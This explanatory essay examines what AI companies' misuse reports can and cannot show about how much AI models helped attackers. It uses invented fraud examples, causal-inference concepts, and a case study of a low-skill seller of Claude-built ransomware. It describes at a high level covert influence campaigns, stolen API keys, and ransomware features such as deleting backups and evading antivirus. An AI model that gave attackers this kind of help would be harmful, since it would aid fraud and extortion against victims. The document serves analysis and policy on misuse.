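# What documented AI misuse shows about counterfactual uplift

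## What a misuse report contains, and what uplift means

AI misuse reports are published accounts of how people have used, or tried to use, AI models for malicious purposes. The companies that run the models write most of them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes similar accounts. The people described in these reports, whom security researchers call threat actors, range from romance scammers to state intelligence services. Journalists and policymakers often read the reports as evidence of how much harm AI is causing.

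A misuse report can establish that an attacker used a model. It is a separate claim that the model made the attack possible, or made it bigger or quicker than it would otherwise have been. In an invented example, a man who speaks no German uses a chatbot to defraud small German firms with fake invoices. The chatbot writes the emails and codes a payment page that looks like a bank's. Over a month he writes to 2,000 firms, and 20 of them pay. The company behind the chatbot finds his account, closes it and publishes a report about him. Even if everything in the report is true, the reader cannot tell how many of the 20 firms would have kept their money if he had never used the chatbot. Perhaps nearly all of them would have, or perhaps he ran the same fraud the year before with rented software and a cousin who spoke German, and did just as well. The same doubt applies to real cases, including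 that of a low-skilled seller of AI-built ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays).

### How a misuse report comes about

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the work in six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Leads come from automated detection, the company's enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then examine the activity to determine what the user was doing, how, and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. They ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve the company's safeguards, and share some of it with governments, other investigators and the public.

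Companies publish only some misuse cases, and they do not pick them at random. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company warns in the introduction that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has identified. An average over these cases would therefore not describe misuse in general. If the invoice fraudster is included, something about his case was unusual, and the report may leave out many more ordinary fraudsters banned in the same months.

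For the cases it does publish, the company has an unusually close view of one part of the operation, because it holds the prompts, the model's outputs and whatever the user pasted in. That part can be small, as OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) shows. The report has separate headings for the actor, the AI activity, the non-AI activity and the impact. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting a self-described expert community, the International Burke Institute. The institute's website was the core of the operation, and its articles did not come from OpenAI's models. Of 36 articles the investigators sampled, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

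OpenAI could describe the non-AI half of that campaign because a website is public, but much other activity leaves no public trace. Threat actors also spread their work over several models. In October 2025, OpenAI described a likely Russian operation that had ChatGPT write prompts for videos, apparently for use in other models. The company whose model wrote the prompts does not see how they were used.

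A person's prior skill is even harder to determine. An account shows what he asked a model to do, which is a poor guide to what he could have done without it, since experienced programmers also give models easy jobs. Biographical details are occasionally available. For example, Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. This gives some indication of their ability, but nobody tested what they could do unaided.

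A misuse report may also describe the victims. Anthropic writes that it cannot see an influence operation once it is live, and that it then relies on public reporting and data from other platforms. For scams, the main source is often the scammers themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men. According to the operators' own messages, they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure.

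Such figures can be deliberately false. Operators of a Russian campaign in Latin America asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for even if they had played no part in them, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, which covers a report OpenAI published in October 2026. People who report to a funder have good reason to exaggerate their results, and an AI company that reads their account sees the exaggerated figures. Outside evidence sometimes helps in judging a campaign's effect. OpenAI gave this campaign the second-highest rating on a scale of influence operations' impact because politicians in several countries appeared to have commented publicly in response to it.

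Companies may also see less of the misuse over time. The security writer Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, expected threat actors to run models on their own machines within a year, where no company could watch them. That has happened in part. OpenAI found references to locally run Chinese models in one user's descriptions of covert operations. But both companies were still finding large operations on their own services in the autumn of 2026.

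### Uplift and the five baselines

*Uplift* is the difference a model makes to what an actor achieves, compared with a stated alternative. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the actor had not used the model. The *baseline* is the alternative an analyst chooses to measure against, which may differ from the counterfactual. A *substitute* is another way the actor could have got the same help.

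Uplift is the difference, or the ratio, between what the actor achieved with the model and what he would have achieved under the baseline. Without a baseline, it can't be calculated. The invoice fraudster got 20 firms to pay, but the model's contribution could be anything from nothing to nearly everything. He and the figures below are invented.

| Baseline | Firms that would have paid | Uplift from the chatbot |
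|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 18 more firms (10 times as many) |
| A model from two years earlier | 15 | 5 more (1.3 times) |
| A rival or openly downloadable model | 19 | 1 more (1.05 times) |
| Ready-made criminal tools | 16 | 4 more (1.25 times) |
| A hired accomplice | 20 | None |

With no AI at all, the man has a dictionary and a web template, and hardly anyone falls for what he writes. This baseline has to be defined carefully, because online translation services are also AI. If he can still use one, the number of firms fooled might rise from two to eight.

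The older model writes decent German but keeps getting the payment page wrong, and he loses a week to it. Comparing the new model with the older one shows what the new release has added. It is a poor measure of the uplift from AI as a whole, since the older model may already provide most of that uplift.

He could do almost as well with a rival's chatbot, or with a model he can download, which has no account to close. A company deciding how strict to make its safeguards (the refusals, filters, monitoring and bans meant to stop malicious use) has to consider this baseline above all, because a user it refuses may go elsewhere.

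The ready-made criminal tool in this example is a phishing kit, a package of fake web pages and message templates that the fraudster can rent. He does a little worse with the kit than with the chatbot, because its German is stiff and spam filters recognise some of the wording. The German-speaking accomplice does exactly as well as the chatbot, and the victims lose the same amount, but he wants half the proceeds and might one day talk to the police. Compared with using the accomplice, using the chatbot doubles the fraudster's income without increasing the number of firms defrauded. Anyone giving an uplift figure therefore needs to name the outcome measured as well as the baseline.

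None of the five baselines is correct for every purpose, but the counterfactual is a fact about which substitute this man would have found, could have afforded and would have bothered to use. The fact that a kit was for sale doesn't mean he would have bought it, and assuming so makes uplift look smaller than it is. Many would-be fraudsters never find the seller or don't trust him. The opposite mistake is to assume that someone cut off from one chatbot would have given up.

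Investigators can usually only guess what an actor would do without the model, but OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a rare case in which they could see it. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, by then under way. Investigators found matching hashtags and memes online, which did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The refusal had not stopped the campaign, but the case doesn't show whether ChatGPT's help would have made it more effective. The campaign did have room to improve, since none of its YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views.

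Uplift can also be negative, because using a monitored model may expose the user. OpenAI says of the Burke Institute campaign that even a supporting use of AI can expose the wider operation. If the fraudster would have stayed undetected with his rented kit, using the chatbot left him worse off.

For a whole population of attackers, *volume uplift* is the corresponding measure in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025):

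volume uplift = (attempts × actors, with AI) ÷ (attempts × actors, at baseline)

Suppose that without AI, 200 people would each attempt 10 invoice frauds a year, and that with AI, 300 people each attempt 20. Attempts rise from 2,000 to 6,000 a year, so volume uplift is 3. Part of the increase comes from people making twice as many attempts each, and the rest comes from the 100 people who would not have attempted these frauds without AI. A file on one fraudster cannot show whether he is one of those 100.

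Some companies do name a baseline when they set rules for their own models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, relative to unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Another criterion is whether existing tools could already produce the harm at the same scale, by the same kind of actor and for the same cost. A fixed year helps reveal a large change that builds up over many small steps, which could be missed if each new model were compared only with the one before it. But a comparison with 2021 doesn't show what withholding one particular model would achieve today.

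### Speed, scale and depth

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI" and considers its speed, scale and depth. For the invoice fraudster, speed would be the number of days from having the idea to sending the first email, and scale would be the 2,000 firms. Depth is the least precisely defined of the three. Anthropic describes attackers working across a "broader and deeper surface area" and having access to deeper knowledge, so for the fraudster it might mean getting past the payment page and into a firm's accounts.

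Any one of the three can increase without the others. A model might let the man write to ten times as many firms without making any one email more convincing, and a single score would not show that difference. Each of the three also has to be measured against a comparison. Anthropic reports that one breach of a software company took only hours from first access to bulk data theft, but to tell whether Claude sped it up, we would need to know how long the same people would have taken without it.

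"Without AI" is also the baseline in the first row of the table, and it will usually give the largest uplift. It suits a question about how AI in general has affected crime better than a question about Claude, because a criminal who lost access to Claude in 2026 could still have used other models.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents how other organisations use the word differently. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, count any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute used it to mean the help a bad actor might get with a harmful real-world task. OpenAI seldom used the term, and when it did, it meant changes in performance between successive versions of a model. Anthropic's definition, read literally, would put uplift at zero if a volunteer did far better on a laboratory task with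 a model's help but nobody was harmed.

### Marginal risk

Calls for a baseline developed during a debate over open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Critics feared that such models would help criminals and terrorists, and defenders replied that much of the help was already on the internet. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others proposed judging open models by their marginal risk relative to closed models or pre-existing technologies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a method. It defines marginal risk as the additional risk to society from open models compared with older technologies, closed models or another relevant reference point.

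Their framework has six steps, which apply easily to the invoice fraud. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who the fraudster is, what resources he has and how the fraud works. The analyst then assesses the existing risk, since people faked invoices before chatbots existed, and the existing defences, such as spam filters and bank checks. The next two steps are to look for evidence of added risk and to ask how easily defenders could adapt to it. The last is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. Marginal risk is therefore broader than uplift. A model might give the fraudster considerable uplift but add little to the risk to society if banks began to check payees' names more strictly.

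Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found six incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot show on its own that open models increased the risk. They also made two trial assessments themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. The marginal risk was considerable, in their judgment, for faked sexual images of real people, because open models let non-experts make images that once required skill with Photoshop.

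Judgements of this kind go out of date. Vulnerability searches received their low rating partly because, as of February 2024, there was no known case of malicious users automating the work with an open model. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing a group whose automated research with Claude had found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. Claude is a closed model, so the case does not refute the 2024 assessment of open models, but anyone repeating that assessment now would have to start from a different baseline.

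## Why use alone does not establish uplift

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) said that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Of the 2,811 attacks in its records, 2,272 came from groups it classed as users of AI. One group, LockBit, accounted for 815. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, security experts objected that the paper offered no evidence for its claims about AI, and MIT's Sloan School of Management withdrew it.

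The headline would still have been unsupported with better evidence that the groups used AI. If all of them had used it, the 80% would be the share of attacks carried out by groups that use AI. It would not measure how many of those attacks would have failed, or never begun, without AI.

### The missing premise

Many readings of misuse reports rest on the same inference:

1. The attacker used a model.
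2. Harm followed.
3. Therefore the model made the difference.

The conclusion also requires a third premise, that the harm would have been absent, smaller or later without the model. A misuse report usually supports the first premise well and sometimes supports the second, but it rarely contains much evidence for this third one.

Courts face this problem when someone blames a product for an illness. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) discusses a lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show both that the drug can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court ruled for Pfizer. It left open whether the highest dose could cause diabetes, but found that the women in the two test cases could not establish that the drug had caused their diabetes.

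As Dawid and Musio point out, both events in a case like this are known. The woman took the drug, and she has diabetes. The uncertainty is about whether the drug caused the diabetes, and more detail about either event may not settle that. Likewise, a complete log of an attacker's chats would show everything he asked for and received, but it might not show whether he had another way to get it.

Direct evidence of how a harm came about helps show what caused it. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, gives the example of a bullet in a dead man that ballistics experts can match to a particular gun. Chatbot-written code on a fake payment page similarly shows that the model's work was part of the fraud. But it is weaker evidence that the harm depended on the model, because a fraudster without a chatbot can often rent a payment page, while few people who are shot would have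 died that day anyway.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians express the missing premise in terms of *potential outcomes*. For a given attacker and attack, let Y1 be the outcome with the model and Y0 the outcome without it, where 1 means success and 0 means failure. The model made the difference if Y1 = 1 and Y0 = 0. If both are 1, the attacker would have succeeded without the model.

When an attacker has used the model, investigators can at best observe the outcome with it (Y1). Nobody can observe the outcome without it (Y0), because the attacker cannot carry out the same attack both ways at the same moment. Höfler describes causal inference as a problem of missing data for this reason. Two successful attackers may leave identical records even if only one of them needed the model.

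Y0 also has no definite value until the analyst has chosen a baseline and a time period. Suppose a gang breaks into a firm on Monday with a model's help and would have got in on Friday without it. The model made the difference if the outcome is a break-in by Tuesday, but not if it is a break-in within the month.

Health statistics can miss harm of this kind. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example in which two people are exposed to a hazard and each has an unexposed twin. One exposed person dies early, and that person's twin dies later but before the study ends. The other pair survive. Each group has one death, so the risk looks the same with and without exposure, even though the exposure shortened one person's life by years. A yearly count of breaches would miss an AI model's effect on speed in the same way.

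The choice of comparison can also be partly a matter of policy. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) illustrates this with lawsuits in which governments sued tobacco companies to recover the health costs of smoking, on the grounds that the companies had not told the public of the dangers when they first knew. Smokers tend to die younger, so one could argue that smoking had saved the health services money. Courts have usually refused to hear that defence. They compare the real world with an imagined one in which people live just as long as they really did, but in better health.

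### Effects of causes and causes of effects

Dawid and colleagues distinguish two questions with the example of Ann, who has a headache. Before she takes an aspirin, she wants to know whether it would help, which is a question about the *effects of causes*. Once she has taken it and the headache is gone, she wonders whether the aspirin cured it, which is a question about the *causes of effects*. John Stuart Mill drew this distinction in 1843 and thought the effects of causes were far easier to study.

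In one example, a large randomised trial finds that 30% of people with headaches recover within half an hour if they take aspirin, and 12% if they do not. If Ann, who has a headache, resembles the people in the trial, these figures are her chances of recovering with and without aspirin. If she takes aspirin and recovers, it is harder to know whether the aspirin was the cause, because some of the 30% would have recovered anyway and she may be one of them.

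Governments and AI companies ask two kinds of question about misuse. Someone deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know how much less harm to expect if attackers lose access to it, and can answer that without knowing which past attacks depended on the model. Someone who blames a model for a particular attack is asking what caused that attack, which is harder to answer. Because misuse reports describe particular attacks, readers tend to ask the second question.

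### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study a quantity that answers the harder question as well as statistics can. The *probability of necessity*, or PN, is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both did in fact occur. For an attacker who used a model:

PN = P(Y0 = 0, given that he used the model and succeeded)

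Let p1 be the success rate of attackers who use the model and p0 the success rate of those who do not. If the two groups are comparable, so that users would have succeeded at the rate p0 without the model, PN must lie between two bounds:

max(0, p1 − p0) ÷ p1 ≤ PN ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0) ÷ p1

The chance that the aspirin cured Ann is at least (0.30 − 0.12) ÷ 0.30, or 60%, and could be as high as 100%. A bigger trial of the same kind could not narrow this range.

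The range remains because a treatment can hurt some people while helping others. A model might rescue ten attacks and ruin four, for example by writing code that fails at the wrong moment or by leading the company to the attacker. The success rates would then show a net gain of six, although ten of the successes depended on the model. If the model never hinders anyone, the lower bound is the exact answer:

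PN = (p1 − p0) ÷ p1

Epidemiologists often call this ratio the attributable fraction. Tian and Pearl object to the name because the ratio only compares two rates. It measures causation only if the groups are comparable and the cause never prevents the outcome.

Attackers who use AI may well differ from those who do not. Bugcrowd's *Three years of AI innovation and hacking* surveyed more than 2,000 hackers and found that the more experienced were slightly more likely to have adopted AI tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over 80% of Ethical Hackers Now Use AI* makes clear that the respondents were ethical hackers, who look for security flaws so that companies can fix them, so the survey is only indirect evidence about criminals. If experienced criminals are also more likely to use AI, comparing users with non-users would make AI look more useful than it is, because some of the difference would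 come from experience.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model has no effect on success, and skilled attackers succeed 55% of the time while novices succeed 2% of the time. If 60% of the model's users are skilled but only 20% of non-users are, users succeed at a rate of 33.8% and non-users at 12.6%. Under the formula, the model would account for 63% of users' successes even though it had no effect.

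Randomisation removes this error, and experiments such as the one in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) could provide an estimate of p0. But a trial average can be wrong for people who chose the treatment themselves. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with made-up figures for a drug. In a trial, 16 in every 1,000 patients who received the drug died, compared with 14 in every 1,000 who did not receive it. By the formula, the drug therefore caused only 12.5% of deaths among those who took it.

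Outside the trial, patients chose whether to take the drug, and half did. Of every 1,000 patients, 15 died, of whom one had taken the drug and 14 had not. The trial shows that 14 in every 1,000 would have died if nobody had taken it. The 14 deaths among non-users account for all of those, so the patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it, and PN is 100%. In this example, the terminally ill patients had avoided the drug, which could not be inferred from either set of figures alone.

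Suppose analysts have only records of who used a model and who succeeded, and cannot assume that users and non-users are comparable. Then the probability that a successful user would have failed without the model (the probability of necessity, or PN) can be anything from 0 to 100%. Misuse reports usually provide even less information than these records, because they don't include non-users.

### A worked example

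The *attributable share* is the fraction of harms involving AI that would not have happened under the baseline. It is the average PN across successful attacks. In an illustrative case, a hundred attackers each use AI to attempt one attack, and the model hinders none of them.

| | Attackers | Success rate with AI | Success rate without AI | Successes with AI | Expected successes without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
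| Skilled | 20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 12 | 11 |
| Novices | 80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 8 | 1.6 |
| All | 100 | 0.20 | 0.126 | 20 | 12.6 |

Twenty attacks succeed with AI, and 12.6 would have succeeded without it. AI therefore added 7.4 successes, so the attributable share is 7.4 ÷ 20, or 37%. A count of AI-enabled attacks would include all 20, because every successful attacker used AI.

The average combines two very different groups. AI was responsible for one success in 12 (8%) among the skilled attackers and 6.4 in 8 (80%) among the novices. An investigator with a file on one successful attacker therefore needs to know which group he belongs to, but his account seldom shows this.

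If the baseline is a rival company's model instead of no AI, and the skilled would succeed with that model at a rate of 0.58 and the novices at 0.08, there would have been 18 successes without the original model. The attributable share then falls to 10%, although the attacks and the evidence about them are the same. Höfler explains that medical researchers make a similar choice of baseline when they test a new drug against a placebo or against a drug already known to work.

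The 37% figure also depends on the assumption that the model never hinders an attacker. Without that assumption, 37% is only the lower bound for the no-AI baseline, and the bounds for the two groups together allow anything up to 85%. A share somewhat above 37% is quite possible, but the top of that range is hard to believe. Of the 20 skilled attackers, nine would have failed without AI, and the model would have to have helped all nine succeed while causing eight attacks to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

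American courts have often asked whether a product at least doubled the risk of the harm, because PN must then exceed 50% if the groups are comparable. In the example, AI raises the success rate by a factor of only 1.6. Dawid and Musio warn against concluding from such a figure that the cause was probably not responsible. PN could still exceed 50% unless we can rule out that AI caused some attempts to fail.

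### The spread of AI use

The more widely attackers use AI, the less an analyst can learn from its use in any one case. Early on, perhaps 40% of successful attackers used AI when it mattered to the result and only 5% when it did not. Evidence of use would then be eight times as likely if AI mattered, so an analyst who started at even odds and found such evidence should be 89% confident that it did.

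Suppose instead that 95% of successful attackers use AI when it matters and 90% when it does not, because they use it for most of their work. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or 1.06, so the same analyst's estimate that AI mattered rises from 50% to 51%. These percentages are invented, but adoption seems to be rising toward those levels. In Bugcrowd's survey, about 82% of the ethical hackers used AI, up from 64% in 2023.

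A rising count of attacks involving AI is poor evidence of rising uplift, since the count would rise even if attackers were merely moving familiar work to a new tool. Details of how someone used the model can be much more informative. For example, Anthropic reports that some intruders may not understand the networks they break into and leave the specifics to the model. This is some evidence that those intruders would have struggled without AI. It is weaker evidence of how they would have done with another company's model.

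### Selection by detection and publication

The worked example counts every successful attacker who used AI. An AI company knows only about the attackers it detects, and the public learns only about those the company chooses to describe. Detection and disclosure can each change the apparent attributable share.

Suppose the company detects six of the eight successful novices, because they are careless, but only three of the 12 successful skilled attackers. Among these nine cases, the attributable share is 56%. The company then publishes four of the cases, covering all three skilled attackers and one novice, because sophisticated intrusions are more interesting to read about. Among the published cases, the share is 26%. The true share among all 20 successful attackers is still 37%, and a reader who has only the four published cases cannot calculate it.

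Different detection and publication practices would bias the figures in the opposite direction. A company might prefer to publish cases in which the model did an unusually large share of the work, and publishers have their own incentives. Cases chosen because they are notable and novel, as Anthropic's are, can still help readers anticipate what attackers may try next.

Detection also affects measured trends in misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques used, so the sample leaves out attackers whose activity was brief or well hidden. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers think attackers' behaviour changed, but acknowledge that better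 detection may have contributed to the rise.

Even a sample drawn from police files or victims' complaints would have gaps. *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that criminals often conceal fraud and that reports do not always specify which models the criminals used.

Bans also make uplift harder to judge, because they can cut an operation short. Anthropic says it disrupted several influence operations before they could build an audience. Their small audiences do not show that the model gave little help, since nobody knows how far the operations would have spread if the company had left the accounts open.

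### People who would not otherwise have tried

Looking at cases one by one can also lead investigators to underestimate uplift. When an attacker is capable, they tend to ask whether he could have succeeded without the model, but the counterfactual depends on whether he would have tried. Someone with the skill to break into a company may not bother if it takes three weeks of tedious work, but may go ahead if a model can do most of it overnight.

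In the worked example, all 100 attackers would have made an attempt without AI. Suppose instead that ten of the 20 skilled attackers would not have tried without it. The expected number of successes without AI falls from 12.6 to 7.1, and the attributable share rises from 37% to about 65%. The ten attackers' files could look the same in both cases, and the ten would still succeed 55% of the time in a test of their unaided ability.

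Success rates can fall while harm grows. If only the 20 skilled attackers would have been active without AI, 11 of them would have succeeded, a rate of 55%. With AI, 80 novices join them, and 20 of the 100 attempts succeed. An analyst who compared only the success rates would see a drop from 55% to 20% and might conclude that AI had made attackers less effective.

Risk modelers can avoid this mistake by treating the number of attackers as a separate quantity. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses four factors: how many actors attempt a type of attack, how often they attempt it, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a successful attempt causes. Besides volume uplift, it distinguishes *efficacy uplift*, a higher chance of success, and *target uplift*, the ability to attack larger, more valuable or better-defended victims. A test that assigns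 volunteers an attack to carry out can measure efficacy uplift, but it cannot show how many people would have chosen to attempt the attack.

Anthropic argues that attacks are likely to increase because AI lowers the skill and labour needed for each campaign while leaving the potential payoff largely unchanged, so targets that were barely worth attacking become profitable. This argument about incentives is plausible, but it does not include a count of new attackers. Some of them may also have switched from another kind of crime, in which case total harm rises by less than the number of new attacks suggests.

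### The argument from willingness to pay

A critic might reply that criminals pay for AI and go to some trouble to steal it, which they probably would not do if it made no difference to them.

People do seek illicit access to AI models. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes an illicit trade in AI accounts, sometimes at 70% to 90% below the normal subscription price. Anthropic reports that one activist hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model and charge the owner's account. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. His stated goal was to reach an unreleased version of Claude. He failed to reach it, but he evidently expected it to be worth having even though other models were available.

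Attackers' willingness to pay for AI access is good evidence that they expect to benefit, and it counts against the view that AI is useless to them. It is weaker evidence about the size of the benefit. Someone who buys a $100 subscription for $20 shows only that he expected at least $20 worth of help, and he may have been wrong. He may not even have received the product he paid for. Anthropic found one group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details.

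Theft is even harder to interpret, because stolen access is valuable for reasons unrelated to the quality of the model's help. Anthropic notes that thieves can resell the keys, run their work at someone else's expense and hide behind the owner's identity. A thief who only wants to resell the keys doesn't need to use the model.

An attacker can benefit greatly from AI without doing more harm to victims. For example, an invoice fraudster who replaces his accomplice with a chatbot keeps the accomplice's half of the proceeds, but his victims lose no more than before.

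When criminals compete, a model can also benefit one of them without adding harm. Suppose two gangs hold the same stolen password and the first to use it will empty the account. A model that makes one gang faster is very valuable to that gang, which succeeds with it (Y1) and fails without it (Y0). But the victim loses the money either way. The simple version of the potential-outcomes method assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Höfler gives the example of contagious disease, where this assumption fails because vaccinating some people protects others. It also fails when criminals compete for victims, so an analyst interested in harm should define the outcome for the victim rather than for the attacker.

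Savings can still lead to harm later. If the fraudster spends the half he no longer gives an accomplice on more lists of firms to target, or if his friends take up the fraud because it has become more profitable, more firms will lose money. The price he was willing to pay for the chatbot cannot show whether that happened. An analyst would need to know what he did with the savings and how many other people began sending fake invoices.

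## The low-skill seller of AI-built ransomware

Most misuse reports don't establish whether the person could have done the same thing without AI, but one case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) seems to. A person in the UK, whom the company calls GTG-5004, used Claude to build ransomware and offered it for sale to other criminals. Anthropic judged that this person could not have built it without AI. If so, the ransomware would not have existed without AI, but an attack carried out with it might still have happened by other means.

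The seller had been active since at least January 2025 on several forums on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software. The ransomware itself cost $400, a full kit with a web console and tools for controlling infected machines cost $800, and a tool for hiding other programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The seller posted video demonstrations and claimed that the products were for education and research only, while advertising them to criminals. Security researchers call this business model, in which one person supplies the ransomware and others carry out the attacks, ransomware-as-a-service.

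The ransomware encrypted files on a victim's computer and on shared network drives, deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps, and had several features for evading security software. According to Anthropic, the seller developed it in stages by directing Claude, starting with basic encryption and evasion and ending with ways to deliver the program and control it remotely. Anthropic does not date these stages, so it is unclear how much of the product existed when the seller first advertised it on 17 January. Anthropic banned the account and introduced new methods of detecting malware on its platform.

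The case raises three questions: whether the seller could have written the code without Claude, whether the seller could have sold ransomware anyway, and whether the buyers would have done less harm without this product. Anthropic's judgement about dependence addresses only the first. A seller who depended entirely on Claude would still add no harm if every buyer would otherwise have used an equally effective product from another source.

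### Whether the seller could have written the code

Anthropic is more cautious in its full report than in the shorter summary on its website. In the report, it writes that the seller "does not appear capable" of implementing encryption or the more specialised Windows code without Claude, and it calls the seller's dependence on Claude "seemingly complete". In the summary, it writes that without Claude the seller "could not implement or troubleshoot core malware components".

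There is good reason to believe this, since the company has the seller's conversations with Claude, which outsiders have not seen. Its reference to troubleshooting is especially informative, because an experienced programmer usually has some idea where to look when code fails. Someone who can only paste in the error message and ask for another attempt probably does not understand the program.

Anthropic describes other malware authors in the same report as skilled. It credits a Russian-speaking developer with strong knowledge of Windows and a Chinese hacker with expertise in several kinds of system, although both used Claude a great deal. Cisco Talos, a threat research group, notes that creating ransomware source code often takes skilled technicians.

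However, outsiders cannot check the judgement because Anthropic has not published the transcripts. The screenshots in its account are of forum posts offering ransomware for sale, which don't show how much the seller understood. Anthropic has an obvious reason to withhold prompts that produced working malware, but it could have reported how often the seller tried and failed to fix a fault.

Heavy use of AI does not by itself show that someone lacks skill. A Swiss security company found that the person who runs The Gentlemen, a ransomware group, "relies heavily on artificial intelligence" to develop and maintain the ransomware (The Hacker News, 2026). The group had claimed 478 victims at the time of that report. But according to Sophos' *GOLD SHERWOOD*, the group's main operator already had experience carrying out attacks for another ransomware operation, Qilin.

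Any claim that the seller could not have written the code should also specify a time frame. Sophos' *‘Junk gun’ ransomware*, a study of forums that mainly attract less skilled criminals, describes a possible career path in which people start by asking basic questions and coding crude malware, and some later develop and sell their own ransomware. Without Claude, the seller might have reached that point a few years later, or given up. Anthropic says such work would previously have required years of training, so the delay could have been long.

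The seller may also have contributed more than Anthropic's heading for the case, "No-code malware", suggests. *AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says* (IT Brew, 2026) reports that an analyst at the security company Huntress found that AI wrote scripts well, but that complex malware in languages such as Go and Rust still took "a lot of tuning" by the attacker. That was in March 2026, more than a year after the seller's first advertisement. Anthropic does not say which language the seller's ransomware used, so persistence and a sense of what buyers wanted may have been enough. But somebody still had to direct the work and decide when a version was good enough to sell.

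It is also unclear what the seller could have done with a different model. Anthropic writes of dependence on AI and dependence on Claude almost interchangeably, and says its cases probably reflect how criminals use all the leading models. If they do, a competitor's model might have given similar help, and Claude's own uplift could be small.

The company's judgement is most convincing as the narrow claim that this person could not have written this program in early 2025 without help from some AI model.

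### Whether the seller could have sold ransomware anyway

People can sell ransomware without writing it. From September 2021 onwards, criminals leaked the source code or builders of several well-known families, including Babuk, Conti, Chaos and LockBit 3.0, according to Cisco Talos. A builder is a program that lets the user make customised ransomware without programming, by picking options from a menu.

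People began using the LockBit builder soon after it leaked in September 2022. *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs*, from the security company Kaspersky, covers 396 samples of LockBit ransomware, most of them made with the leaked builders. Many had settings close to the defaults. In 77 cases the ransom note did not mention LockBit, which suggests outsiders were using the gang's software under their own names.

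In early 2025, while GTG-5004 was advertising, an operation called Babuk 2.0 was still reusing existing ransomware. It had a Telegram channel for affiliates, who carry out attacks with a group's software in return for a share of the ransoms. Rapid7 (2025) examined ransomware from that channel and found that it was LockBit 3.0 under another name. Its operators had not needed to write new ransomware or have a model write it.

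Criminals could also buy cheap ransomware or join affiliate programmes. The table compares GTG-5004's ransomware with alternatives documented by Cisco Talos, Sophos, Searchlight Cyber's *LockBit in its Own Words* (2025) and Büyükkaya, an analyst at the security company EclecticIQ.

| Source of ransomware | When available | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked code and builders | From September 2021 | Free |
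| Independent sellers on four criminal forums | June 2023 to February 2024 | Median $375, lowest $20 |
| LockBit's entry-level affiliate programme | From December 2024 | $777 to join, plus a share of ransoms |
| GTG-5004 | From January 2025 | $400 for the ransomware, $800 for the full kit |
| GLOBAL GROUP's affiliate programme | From June 2025 | 20% of ransoms |

The seller's price of $400 was close to the median that Sophos found among 19 cheap varieties of ransomware. Two of the 19 were free from the start, and the developer of a third, Kryptina, gave it away after struggling to sell it. The study period began about six months after ChatGPT came out, so some of the sellers may have used a chatbot, and these figures are not a clean baseline for ransomware made without AI.

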